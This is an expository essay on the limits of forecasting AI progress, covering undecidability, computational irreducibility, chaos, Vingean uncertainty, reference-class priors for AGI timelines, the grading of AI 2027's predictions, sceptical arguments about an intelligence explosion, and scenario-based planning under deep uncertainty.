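Alfonseca and colleagues give an example in which particular cases can be solved even though no general method exists. A *Turing machine* is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A *busy beaver* is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. In 2021 about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. Larger machines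 need new methods, which must become more complicated without limit as the number of states grows. One machine with six states runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer working alone on a fixed input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so in principle we could find out which by waiting. This is little help in practice, because even 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states.

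Nobody has an exact definition of harm to put into a proof, and this is a more serious obstacle to proving AI safe than the one the theorem describes. Alfonseca and colleagues leave it out by treating harming humans as an explicit instruction that a checker could recognise. They also note that engineers have proved programs correct only in restricted settings, such as train scheduling. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may have unforeseen consequences. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate checker could make the error rate as small as we like, though never zero, and that people use smartphones every day without proof that the phones are safe.

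### Processes with no shortcut

A saver who deposits 1,000 at 5% annual interest can calculate the balance after twenty years as 1,000 × 1.05²⁰, without working out the nineteen balances in between. Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, argues that many processes have no such shortcut and calls them *computationally irreducible*. The philosopher Mark Bedau named a related idea in *Weak Emergence* (1997). As *Strengthening Weak Emergence* summarises his account, a large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if nobody can derive it from the starting state and the rules except by simulation. Some philosophers object that this describes what we can know about the system rather than what the system is like, but what we can know is what matters to a forecaster.

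Both ideas are easiest to see in a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all change colour at once according to a fixed rule. In the rule that Wolfram numbers 146, a cell is black at the next step in two cases: if it and both its neighbours are black now, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Here are a starting row and the next three steps, with white cells beyond both ends:

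```
. . . . # . . # # # # # # # . # . . . .
. . . # . # # . # # # # # . . . # . . .
. . # . . . . . . # # # . # . # . # . .
. # . # . . . . # . # . . . . . . . # .
```

From most starting rows the pattern looks random, and there is no obvious way to tell what colour a given cell will be after a million steps without calculating every step. But the solid block in the middle shrinks from seven cells to five, three and one. Under this rule, three black cells can appear side by side only where there were five the step before. We can therefore predict, without calculating any rows, that if the longest block in a row has 1,000 cells, there will be no block of three or more after 499 steps, whatever the rest of the row looks like.

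In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for predictions of this kind in all 256 of the simplest automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only some of the information about each block, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. This worked for 240 of the 256. For rule 146, they grouped the cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then followed a very simple rule under which black areas shrink.

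Nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible, but they also succeeded with rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is irreducible. However, one of their predictions for rule 110 was trivial, namely that a certain pattern of five cells never appears after the start. They failed with 16 automata, including the random-looking rule 30, and did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. So an irreducible process may have predictable features, but they may not be the ones we care about. Wolfram points out that even whether a pattern eventually dies out, repeats or grows for ever can be undecidable in the same way as the halting problem.

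Averages are often predictable, but sometimes only after somebody has watched the process. In the Game of Life, an automaton on a grid, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. If a share p of the cells is alive, and we treat neighbours as independent of one another, the rules give the share at the next step as

$$p' = 28p^3(1-p)^5(3-p)$$

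A calculation that treats the cells in Conway's Game of Life as independent predicts that a half-full board will settle at 37 per cent live cells. Real boards that start at random settle at about 3 per cent, because the surviving cells belong to small stable clusters and so are not independent. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple equations for the averages predict such large-scale properties better than a model built up from the game's rules, which predicts them badly, but the equations work well only after they have been fitted to earlier simulations.

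The scaling laws for loss resemble Schmickl's fitted equations, because researchers fit them to earlier runs instead of deriving them from the rules of training. They can therefore work well even if training has no shortcut.

A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) draws a far stronger conclusion, that computer scientists have proved every aspect of the world unpredictable because there are too few shortcuts for all the possible processes. This reasoning has the same gap as the argument based on the number of possible schemers. Most possible processes may have no shortcut, but the ones that people study and build are not a random sample. Even without a shortcut, we can predict a process if we can run it faster than it happens, as weather forecasters do in Simon's example. The lack of a shortcut is a bigger problem for predicting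 AI development, which depends on people, companies and experiments that nobody can run through in advance.

### Errors in the data and errors in the equation

Even with a shortcut, a forecast can fail because nobody can measure the starting point exactly. The *logistic map* is a simple equation for a population x, expressed as a share of its maximum:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$$

The table follows two populations that differ at the start by one part in 2,000.

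| Step | Start at 0.2000 | Start at 0.2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.371 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.249 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.753 |
| 13 | 0.000 | 0.743 |

This is *chaos*, or sensitivity to initial conditions. It is different from irreducibility, because here we can jump straight to any step with a formula:

$$x_n = \sin^2\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right)$$

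But the factor 2ⁿ doubles any error in the starting angle at every step, so measuring that angle a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten steps.

The research group AI Impacts works out the same limit for a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce, so an error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Greater intelligence would not let a machine measure the ball's position more finely than an atom's width, so chaos lets us predict that even a superintelligent AI won't be able to forecast a free-running pinball much further than we can. A player with flippers can still control where the ball goes by correcting its path as it moves.

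Averages often remain predictable in chaotic systems. From almost any starting value, the logistic map averages 0.5 in the long run and is below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time. Similarly, *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but anyone can predict that the air pressure will be much the same in an hour.

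These averages are accurate only if the equation is. If we replace the 4 in the logistic map with 3.8, the population wanders irregularly between about 0.18 and 0.95. If we replace it with 3.83, less than 1 per cent more, the population settles into a cycle of three values: 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. A forecaster who used 3.8 when the truth was 3.83 would expect the population to be between 0.6 and 0.9 fairly often, but once it settled into the cycle, it would never be in that range. Measuring the starting population more carefully wouldn't help.

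The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and two colleagues examined a harder case in 2014. In their example, a forecaster uses the logistic map to predict the number of fish in a pond, but the true equation has a small extra term. No choice of constant can fully repair the forecast, because the equation has the wrong form. Even if the forecaster starts with the right probabilities for the number of fish, they can be badly wrong within a few steps. Erica Thompson named this the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect in chaos theory. Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin object that the fish example doesn't show that small errors in the equations usually ruin a forecast, and that it doesn't discredit climate projections. The example does show that forecasters can't assume a small error in the equation will cause only a small error in the forecast.

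For AI timelines, errors in the equation are a greater concern than errors in measuring today's ability. The growth equation with an exponent r is not chaotic, and a small error in today's level of ability changes its forecasts only slightly, except close to a singularity. A small error in r can change them far more, and measuring today's ability more precisely wouldn't correct it. Training a single network looks more like chaos, because changing the random seed was enough to make McCoy's 100 networks differ widely.

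### Unpredictable moves, predictable winners

The remaining argument is about minds. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, in a letter that *Vingean uncertainty* quotes: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall" across the future, and that once machines surpass us "our models must be discarded". He still predicted when machines would surpass us, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

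Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it did by making that move. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves unaided.

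They could still predict that it would try to win, and would usually succeed. *Vingean uncertainty* separates the two kinds of prediction with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move, perhaps 5 per cent for each of 20. RandomBlue draws its move at random according to those probabilities. You have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered.

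Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict the arrival. A commenter replies that this isn't mysterious, because a thermostat is predictable in the same way. We can predict that a room will stay at 20°C without knowing when the heating will switch on. In both cases something keeps correcting deviations from a target, so the result is easier to predict than the steps. We can predict the result only if we know the target and the system is powerful enough to reach it, which a heating system may not be if all the windows are open in winter.

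Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's idea into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligent system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict its decisions. Yampolskiy's claim is about predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he applies it even when we know the system's final goals. He allows that statistical predictions can be better than chance.

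The proof shows at most that people can't predict *every* decision by their own reasoning. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. A reader's comment on the Arbital page points out that a person could also work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculations. But an identical computer running the same program could reproduce them just as fast as Deep Blue, and its owner wouldn't have to play chess well. Vinge's Principle also fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people know how to play perfectly and no machine can outplay them.

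Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe. This doesn't follow merely from our inability to predict an AI's moves, because safety usually depends on limits to what it will do rather than on its exact moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a beginner who can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Such limits are harder to find outside a game because nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. Some come from physics and chemistry, which give us good reason to think that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. We can be much less confident about what an agent could persuade people to do, because human psychology is complicated and poorly understood.

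On the podcast that Koçak and colleagues studied, Yampolskiy also compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more while modifying itself. If a safeguard has a one in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it has about a 10 per cent chance of failing within a century. But if that risk halved every year, the total chance of failure would stay below 0.2 per cent for ever. Whether the risk would fall like that depends on engineering, which the proof doesn't cover.

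### Four kinds of forecast

The four arguments limit different kinds of forecast. A forecast may concern a system's exact behaviour, an aggregate trend, a bound the system will not cross, or the result it will eventually reach. For all of these, Rice's theorem rules out a single method that answers an exact question about every program, but it does not rule out answering the question for one particular program. Each of the other arguments applies to only some kinds of forecast. The table separates the two kinds of error that affect the logistic map.

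| Source of difficulty | Exact behaviour | Aggregate trend | Bound | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | Predictable only by running the process | Often predictable after fitting to earlier runs | Often predictable | Sometimes undecidable |
| Error in the starting data | Unpredictable after a short time | Usually still predictable | Usually still predictable | Predictable if nearly all paths lead to it |
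| Error in the equation | May be wrong | May be wrong | May be wrong | May be wrong |
| An agent more capable than us | Mostly unpredictable | Its rate of success is predictable | Predictable if we know its options | Predictable if we know its aim and ability |

A forecast of when AI systems will reach a given time horizon describes an aggregate trend, so the main risk is that it uses the wrong equation. A promise that a system will never cause a catastrophe sets a limit on everything it might do, so developers need to know what it could do in situations nobody has tested. To predict what a superintelligent system would eventually bring about, they need to know its aim. We can infer Deep Blue's aim from the rules of chess, but developers can't yet infer an AI system's aims from its training recipe.

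## Reasoning about a system with no track record

When people can't work out what something will do from its design, they usually look at what similar things have done. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but can estimate the share that will by dividing last year's fires by the number of houses. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI system that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as people can, has never existed, and the lack of past cases is compatible with either a one in ten or a one in a million chance that it will be built next year.

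We also can't find out who is good at predicting the arrival of AGI. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen. Testing this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has evidence about whether expertise in AI or in forecasting matters more here.

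### Ninety-five predicted dates

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so we can at least see how they did it. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

The experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years or more. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39 per cent) by people without relevant expertise. The overall pattern of predictions was almost identical in the two groups, and much the same among the 15 predictions that had already failed. The data gave little support to a popular theory that experts expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five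 years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to be poor at predicting AGI. Research on expertise shows that experts judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, and people who predict AGI do neither. In other fields, simple formulas built from the experts' own criteria often predict better than the experts do, which is a reason to prefer forecasting models to intuition.

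The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the shorter-range predictions could have failed by 2012. A prediction made in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2100, for example, could not have. The study also couldn't measure the accuracy of predictions whose dates hadn't yet passed. But the study gives a reason not to be impressed by a single success. If AGI arrives in 2030, someone who has said "twenty years from now" every year since 1956 will have been right once, in 2010.

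### Choosing what to compare AGI with

Without a track record, forecasters usually rely on a *reference class*, a group of past cases that resemble the new one. AGI resembles several groups, and estimates vary widely depending on which is used. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries four. For each, he asks what probability we should have assigned to AI research succeeding in its first year, which he dates to 1956.

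One class consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. His optimistic estimate from this class is a 1 in 50 chance of success in the first year. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he also gives a conservative estimate of 1 in 300 and a lower limit of 1 in 3,000.

Other people compare AGI to the Industrial Revolution. Davidson assumes that two developments in history have affected work and society that much. If they are farming and the Industrial Revolution, that makes two in about 10,000 years, or a chance of 1 in 5,000 each year. Davidson instead makes each year's chance proportional to that year's technological progress. Because most progress is recent, this raises the chance to 1 in 130 a year, which he treats as an upper limit. Both calculations use the same reference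 class and the same two events, but their results differ by a factor of almost 40.

The economist Robin Hanson has used the dates of past revolutions to argue that another one is due. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing arguments like this by asking whether the pattern would survive if history had gone slightly differently in some respect that the model ignores. If the Industrial Revolution depended on a religious or political accident, its date can't belong to a regular series, so anyone who relies on the series is assuming that it didn't. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does better because it seems to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of a great catastrophe.

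If AGI is more like a new species, the estimated chance of its arrival in any ten-year period is about 1 in 30,000, based on one such arrival, our own, in about 300,000 years. People usually choose this class to predict what happens after AGI arrives rather than when it will arrive, because the arrival of humans went badly for many other animals. Someone who thinks of AGI as a new technology is more likely to expect that people will own it and decide how to use it.

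People who put AI in different classes also disagree about how quickly it will change the economy. Sarma and colleagues report that electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. People who class AI with electricity expect a similar delay. Their opponents reply that advanced AI might help with its own installation, which electricity couldn't do.

Davidson considers all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak. The class with the best data is notable mathematical conjectures, each of which has had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year of research. But he thinks this class is the least relevant, because solving a conjecture is probably not much like building AGI.

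### Counting the years without success

Another approach is to treat every year without AGI as a failed attempt. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the event has the same unknown chance on every trial and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance is equally likely. Applied to a run of failures, his rule gives a chance of success on the next trial of

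$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

after n failures and no successes. AI research has gone 70 years without producing AGI, so the chance for next year is 1/72. To find the chance for the next ten years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure and subtract the result from 1:

$$1 - \frac{71}{72} \times \frac{72}{73} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = 1 - \frac{71}{81} \approx 12\%$$

The rule is less neutral than it looks. It implies that AI research had a 50 per cent chance of producing AGI in its first year and a 91 per cent chance in its first ten. Counting months instead of years raises the chance for the first ten years to 99 per cent. The result also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 27 per cent for the next ten years, while counting from 1800 gives 4 per cent.

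Davidson repairs the rule by replacing the initial 1/2 with a more plausible number, which he takes from the reference classes. If the chance on the first trial is 1/N, then in his preferred version the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, after n failures, is

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table uses 70 failures and the next ten years.

| Source of the first-year chance | First-year chance | AGI within the next ten years |
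|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 12% |
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Transformative developments, upper limit | 1/130 | 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious technologies, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |

Under Laplace's rule, 70 years of failure reduce the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. If we start at 1 in 300, they reduce it only to 1 in 370. The long wait so far is therefore weak evidence against AGI for anyone who already expected a long wait. The choice of starting date also matters much less when the initial chance is low.

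Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also counts a trial each time the total number of researcher-years rises by 1 per cent. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research, gives the same answer as counting years. He estimates that AI research has grown by about 11 per cent a year, so each year contains about two and a half times as many trials. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 as about 40. With N at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

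$$\frac{40}{300+159+40-1} \approx 8\%$$

Counting calendar years gives 16/379, or about 4 per cent. The extra trials before 2020 all failed, which lowers the chance per trial, but the extra trials after 2020 more than offset this.

In a third version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Davidson estimates that this compute grew by almost 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. If developers spend $100 million on the largest run by 2036, it grows by another 3.3 orders of magnitude and the chance of AGI is 7 per cent. If they spend $100 billion, it grows by 6.3 orders of magnitude and the chance is 13 per cent. Davidson's central estimate for this method is higher, at 15 per cent, because he also considers comparisons with the brain and later starting dates.

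*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would cover all 3.3 powers of ten in five and a half years. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, all those trials would also count as failures.

All three versions use the same history, but their central estimates for 2036 are 4, 8 and 15 per cent. Davidson combines them into 8 per cent and finds anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible. Research usually has to complete several steps before it succeeds, so its chance of success isn't the same every year. Davidson also tried a version with steps, and after a few decades its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simpler version's.

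The method's larger limitation is that it deliberately ignores what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. It would give the same answer if AI still couldn't write a sentence. Davidson offers it as a starting point to which people should add other evidence. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rely almost entirely on the evidence about capabilities and progress that he left out.

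### What a match with the data can confirm

That other evidence often comes from a forecasting model that fits the data so far. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) examines how much such a fit proves for models of groundwater and nuclear waste sites, which also have to predict conditions far beyond any observation. It argues that nobody can *verify* such a model in the sense of establishing that it is true, as opposed to the engineers' sense of checking the program.

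Their main reason is that these models describe *open systems*, in which things the model leaves out can affect the result. Suppose you say that if it rains tomorrow, you will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but you go out because your mother has died. Your statement was incomplete rather than false. Now suppose a friend finds you at home revising the paper. The friend can't conclude that it is raining, because you might have stayed in anyway. Similarly, a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model is correct, because a different model might have made the same prediction.

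AI development is an open system, since events that the equations leave out, such as a war, an export ban or a new training method, can change its course. A model can also fit the data well because its errors cancel out, as Winsberg warned, and titotal's six curves show that one set of measurements can support many different forecasts.

A backcast is a weak test if the modeller adjusted the inputs until the model reproduced the past. Some hydrologists therefore fit the model to one part of their data and test it on the other. This *out-of-sample* test is harder to pass by accident. But according to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fails it, and the modeller then adjusts the model further, so the test data are used for fitting too.

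The most demanding test is to publish a forecast and wait. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models' predictions years later. None had been accurate, even though such models often match past data well. Some models misrepresented the system, and others failed because conditions changed in ways the modellers hadn't foreseen. In several cases the data covered too short a period to show the full range of natural conditions. METR's record of time horizons, which goes back only to 2019, could have the same weakness.

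Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can partly *confirm* a model, and that many varied tests confirm it more than a few similar ones. How much a successful test confirms a model depends on what its rivals predicted. Suppose we think two models are equally likely to be right, and one gave a 60 per cent chance to what then happened while the other gave it 20 per cent. The odds are now three to one in favour of the first, so its probability rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If both had given it 60 per cent, the result would not have helped us choose between them. Most of the checks on *The Limits to Growth* were uninformative for this reason.

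Rykiel notes that some ecologists call validation essential while others call it impossible. They disagree partly about what the word means, because a model can deserve more trust after passing a hard test even if no test could prove it true. Oreskes and colleagues think models are most useful for challenging what people already believe and for guiding further study, for example by showing which measurements are most needed.

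### The record of earlier AI systems

Although AGI has no track record, its predecessors do. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the past decade, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplying the three rates gives growth in effective compute of about elevenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold.

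These records are long for a young technology, but they concern the inputs to AI, and the evidence gets weaker as we move from the inputs to what we want to predict. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as robust signals. They give a medium rating to the scaling laws that link compute to performance, and a low rating to predictions of a specific year.

AI 2027 offers a more direct test because it contains dated predictions about ability, revenue and investment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what had happened. They expressed the results as a percentage of the predicted pace. If the world takes 18 months to reach a level that the scenario reaches in 12, progress is at about 67 per cent of that pace. Across their numerical predictions, the figure was about 65 per cent.

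| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Time horizons at 80 per cent success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken curve in its widely shared graph. AI's effect on the speed of research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors now think the effect started smaller than they had assumed. They judge most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, including its account of AI agents that impressed in demonstrations but struggled to find regular users.

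The overall figure depends on how we average. Averaging by category gives between 58 and 66 per cent, while taking all the individual predictions together gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. According to the paper, the second method is worse. A July 2026 update reports that newer data suggested a pace of about 75 per cent, but describes that analysis as preliminary.

AI 2027 got the direction right on most measures, but progress has run at about 65 per cent of the pace it predicted. That is a fairly good result, especially as many people thought the scenario absurd. The forecasters graded themselves, but they published each prediction and its result, so others can check the grades. At the slower pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

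Stretching the scenario this way assumes that its later part will be off by the same proportion as its earlier part. The predictions for 2025 cover the period before AI was doing much of the research. Someone who expects progress to level off in 2028 could have made much the same predictions for 2025, so the grades are weak evidence about the part of AI 2027 that people dispute most.

### If AI changes its own trend

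Past trends are a good guide only while their causes stay the same. People did nearly all the research behind the trends in compute and algorithms. If AI systems take over that work, and better systems then do it faster, growth could leave the old trend entirely. We also have no track record for the systems that would start this process.

Genewein and colleagues point out that under such growth a median forecast may not be much use for decisions. The problem arises even with steady exponential growth. Suppose we think effective compute is equally likely to grow fivefold, tenfold or twentyfold a year. After one year the highest outcome is four times the lowest. After ten years it is about a million times the lowest, and the average of the three is more than 300 times the median. A feedback loop would widen the range further.

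Forecasts could be wrong in either direction. Growth in finite systems usually meets some obstacle and levels off, but Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when that will happen to automated AI research. Ord's result about generation times also suggests that a singularity is unlikely.

Good forecasts about the next year may not help much here. Sarma and colleagues argue that somebody can be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90 per cent on a known test by a given date, but poorly calibrated on when AI will match human abilities in general. Skill at forecasting other subjects may not even carry over to short-term questions about AI. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard in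 the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025.

One such miss proves little, because events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times. Williams adds that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. That is also a single case, and we are more likely to hear about scenarios that came true than ones that didn't. Still, both examples suggest that people have tended to underestimate AI.

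A third example is Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 argument that we can predict how long a large but routine project will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. They illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis, and took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis. If AI can supply insights when developers give it enough computing power, it may become easier to predict when some problems that require a new idea will be solved, though we would have to learn which ones by trying.

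### Two sceptics and the same evidence

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September on Noah Smith's blog, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. He agrees that the loop already exists and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he calculates from current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

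A simple series shows what this threshold means, though it isn't Naam's own calculation. Suppose that each unit of progress made by AI leads to s further units. The total from one initial unit is

$$1 + s + s^2 + s^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

as long as s is below 1. If s is 0.2, the loop adds 25 per cent to the initial gain and then dies away. If it were five times stronger, s would be 1 and the gains would never stop.

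Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas become harder to find, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He compares measured progress with AI 2027 and is much less impressed than its authors were. One of his headings is "The Real World Looks Nothing Like METR or AI 2027".

Naam's figure would be between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where the loop keeps itself going above 1. That is far below Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2. The two estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, but the gap also reflects the poor data on research effort. Naam says that better data are needed and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

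He also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as before counts against part of that case, but it doesn't refute his main claim. AI can speed up research for a time even if each round of improvement leads to a smaller one.

Williams reaches a similar position without trying to measure the loop. In the view he calls the "superintelligence perspective", AI will automate its own development within a few years and far surpass people soon afterwards, and the world will then change faster than ever before. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Because this would be the largest and fastest transformation in history, he thinks we should begin by doubting it.

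That starting point is a choice of reference class. Very few predictions that the world is about to be transformed have come true, but sceptics have often been wrong in recent predictions about what AI would be able to do. Williams acknowledges the sceptics' poor record, so he rejects scepticism that denies what AI can already do or confidently announces that progress is about to stop.

Naam's argument is easier to test than Williams's, because better measurements of the loop could show that Naam's number is wrong. Williams's argument is harder to overturn, but he gives no number. He says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that at most they show that the superintelligence perspective is wrong about speed and scale, not direction. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, also doubts that the explosion is the right thing to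 argue about. He had written in his introduction to Naam's post that AI would probably surpass people in most or all respects before long, even without an intelligence explosion.

Williams concludes that sceptics must accept that the other side may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The direction of the surprises so far supports him, since most involve AI passing tests or solving problems earlier than expected. They are much weaker evidence about how fast laboratories, factories and governments would change once AI could do the thinking.

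## Planning with scenarios when forecasts depend on their inputs

Governments and companies must make some decisions about AI before anyone knows whether Naam or the AI Futures Project is right about the feedback loop. Military planners have long faced the same difficulty. In April 1982, a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had occupied. Everyone at RAND knew which forces the two sides had, and staff who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the fighting. The modellers declined, saying that the simulations gave "insight" rather than predictions. The doubters wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the model's predictions.

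### Using a model to explore assumptions

Ten years later Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, gave a fuller answer. Some very large simulations, such as those of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions, predict well because engineers can check them by experiment. Nobody can run repeated experiments to check a combat simulation of World War III. Bankes argues that each run of such a model is an experiment on the model itself. It shows what would follow if the assumptions were true, but gives no direct evidence about the world. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) calls this use *exploratory modelling* and warns that people often confuse it with prediction.

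A simulation is useful here even if it only returns its assumptions, because the user wants to know what those assumptions imply. When Boyd added technology to Forrester's simulation, the collapse disappeared. He couldn't tell from this whether the world would collapse, but he had found an assumption that decided the result. Sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs or equations to see how much the output changes) is a check on a predictive model's answer, but Bankes writes that it is the main result in exploratory work.

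Modellers who can't test a model often add detail to make it convincing, but Bankes says this gives only an illusion of realism. He imagines a combat simulation with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Setting up a run takes so long that the staff can try only a few cases, so they never find out which inputs matter. He would rather have several simple models, each built to answer one question.

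He compares the computer to a blackboard. Nobody believes a conclusion just because somebody worked it out on a blackboard, and an argument that uses a computer should also persuade people by its steps. Such an argument might show that a policy works under every assumption the analysts could think of, or that it fails only when two things go wrong together. It can still mislead if the analysts missed the assumption that turns out to be true.

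### Starting from the plan

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe a procedure based on this idea in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. The procedure, called *robust decision making*, starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. They recommend it under *deep uncertainty*, when the people making a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. The usual procedure is to agree on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it, but people may then argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or choose a plan that fails because the forecast was wrong.

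In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan without considering climate change. Two years later RAND helped test it. The agency's managers and the people it served first set out their goals, their options and what they were unsure about. They counted the plan as failing if it cost at least 20 per cent more than expected, including the cost of any shortages. Analysts then ran a model of the water system under 200 sets of assumptions, and the plan failed in about 120 of them.

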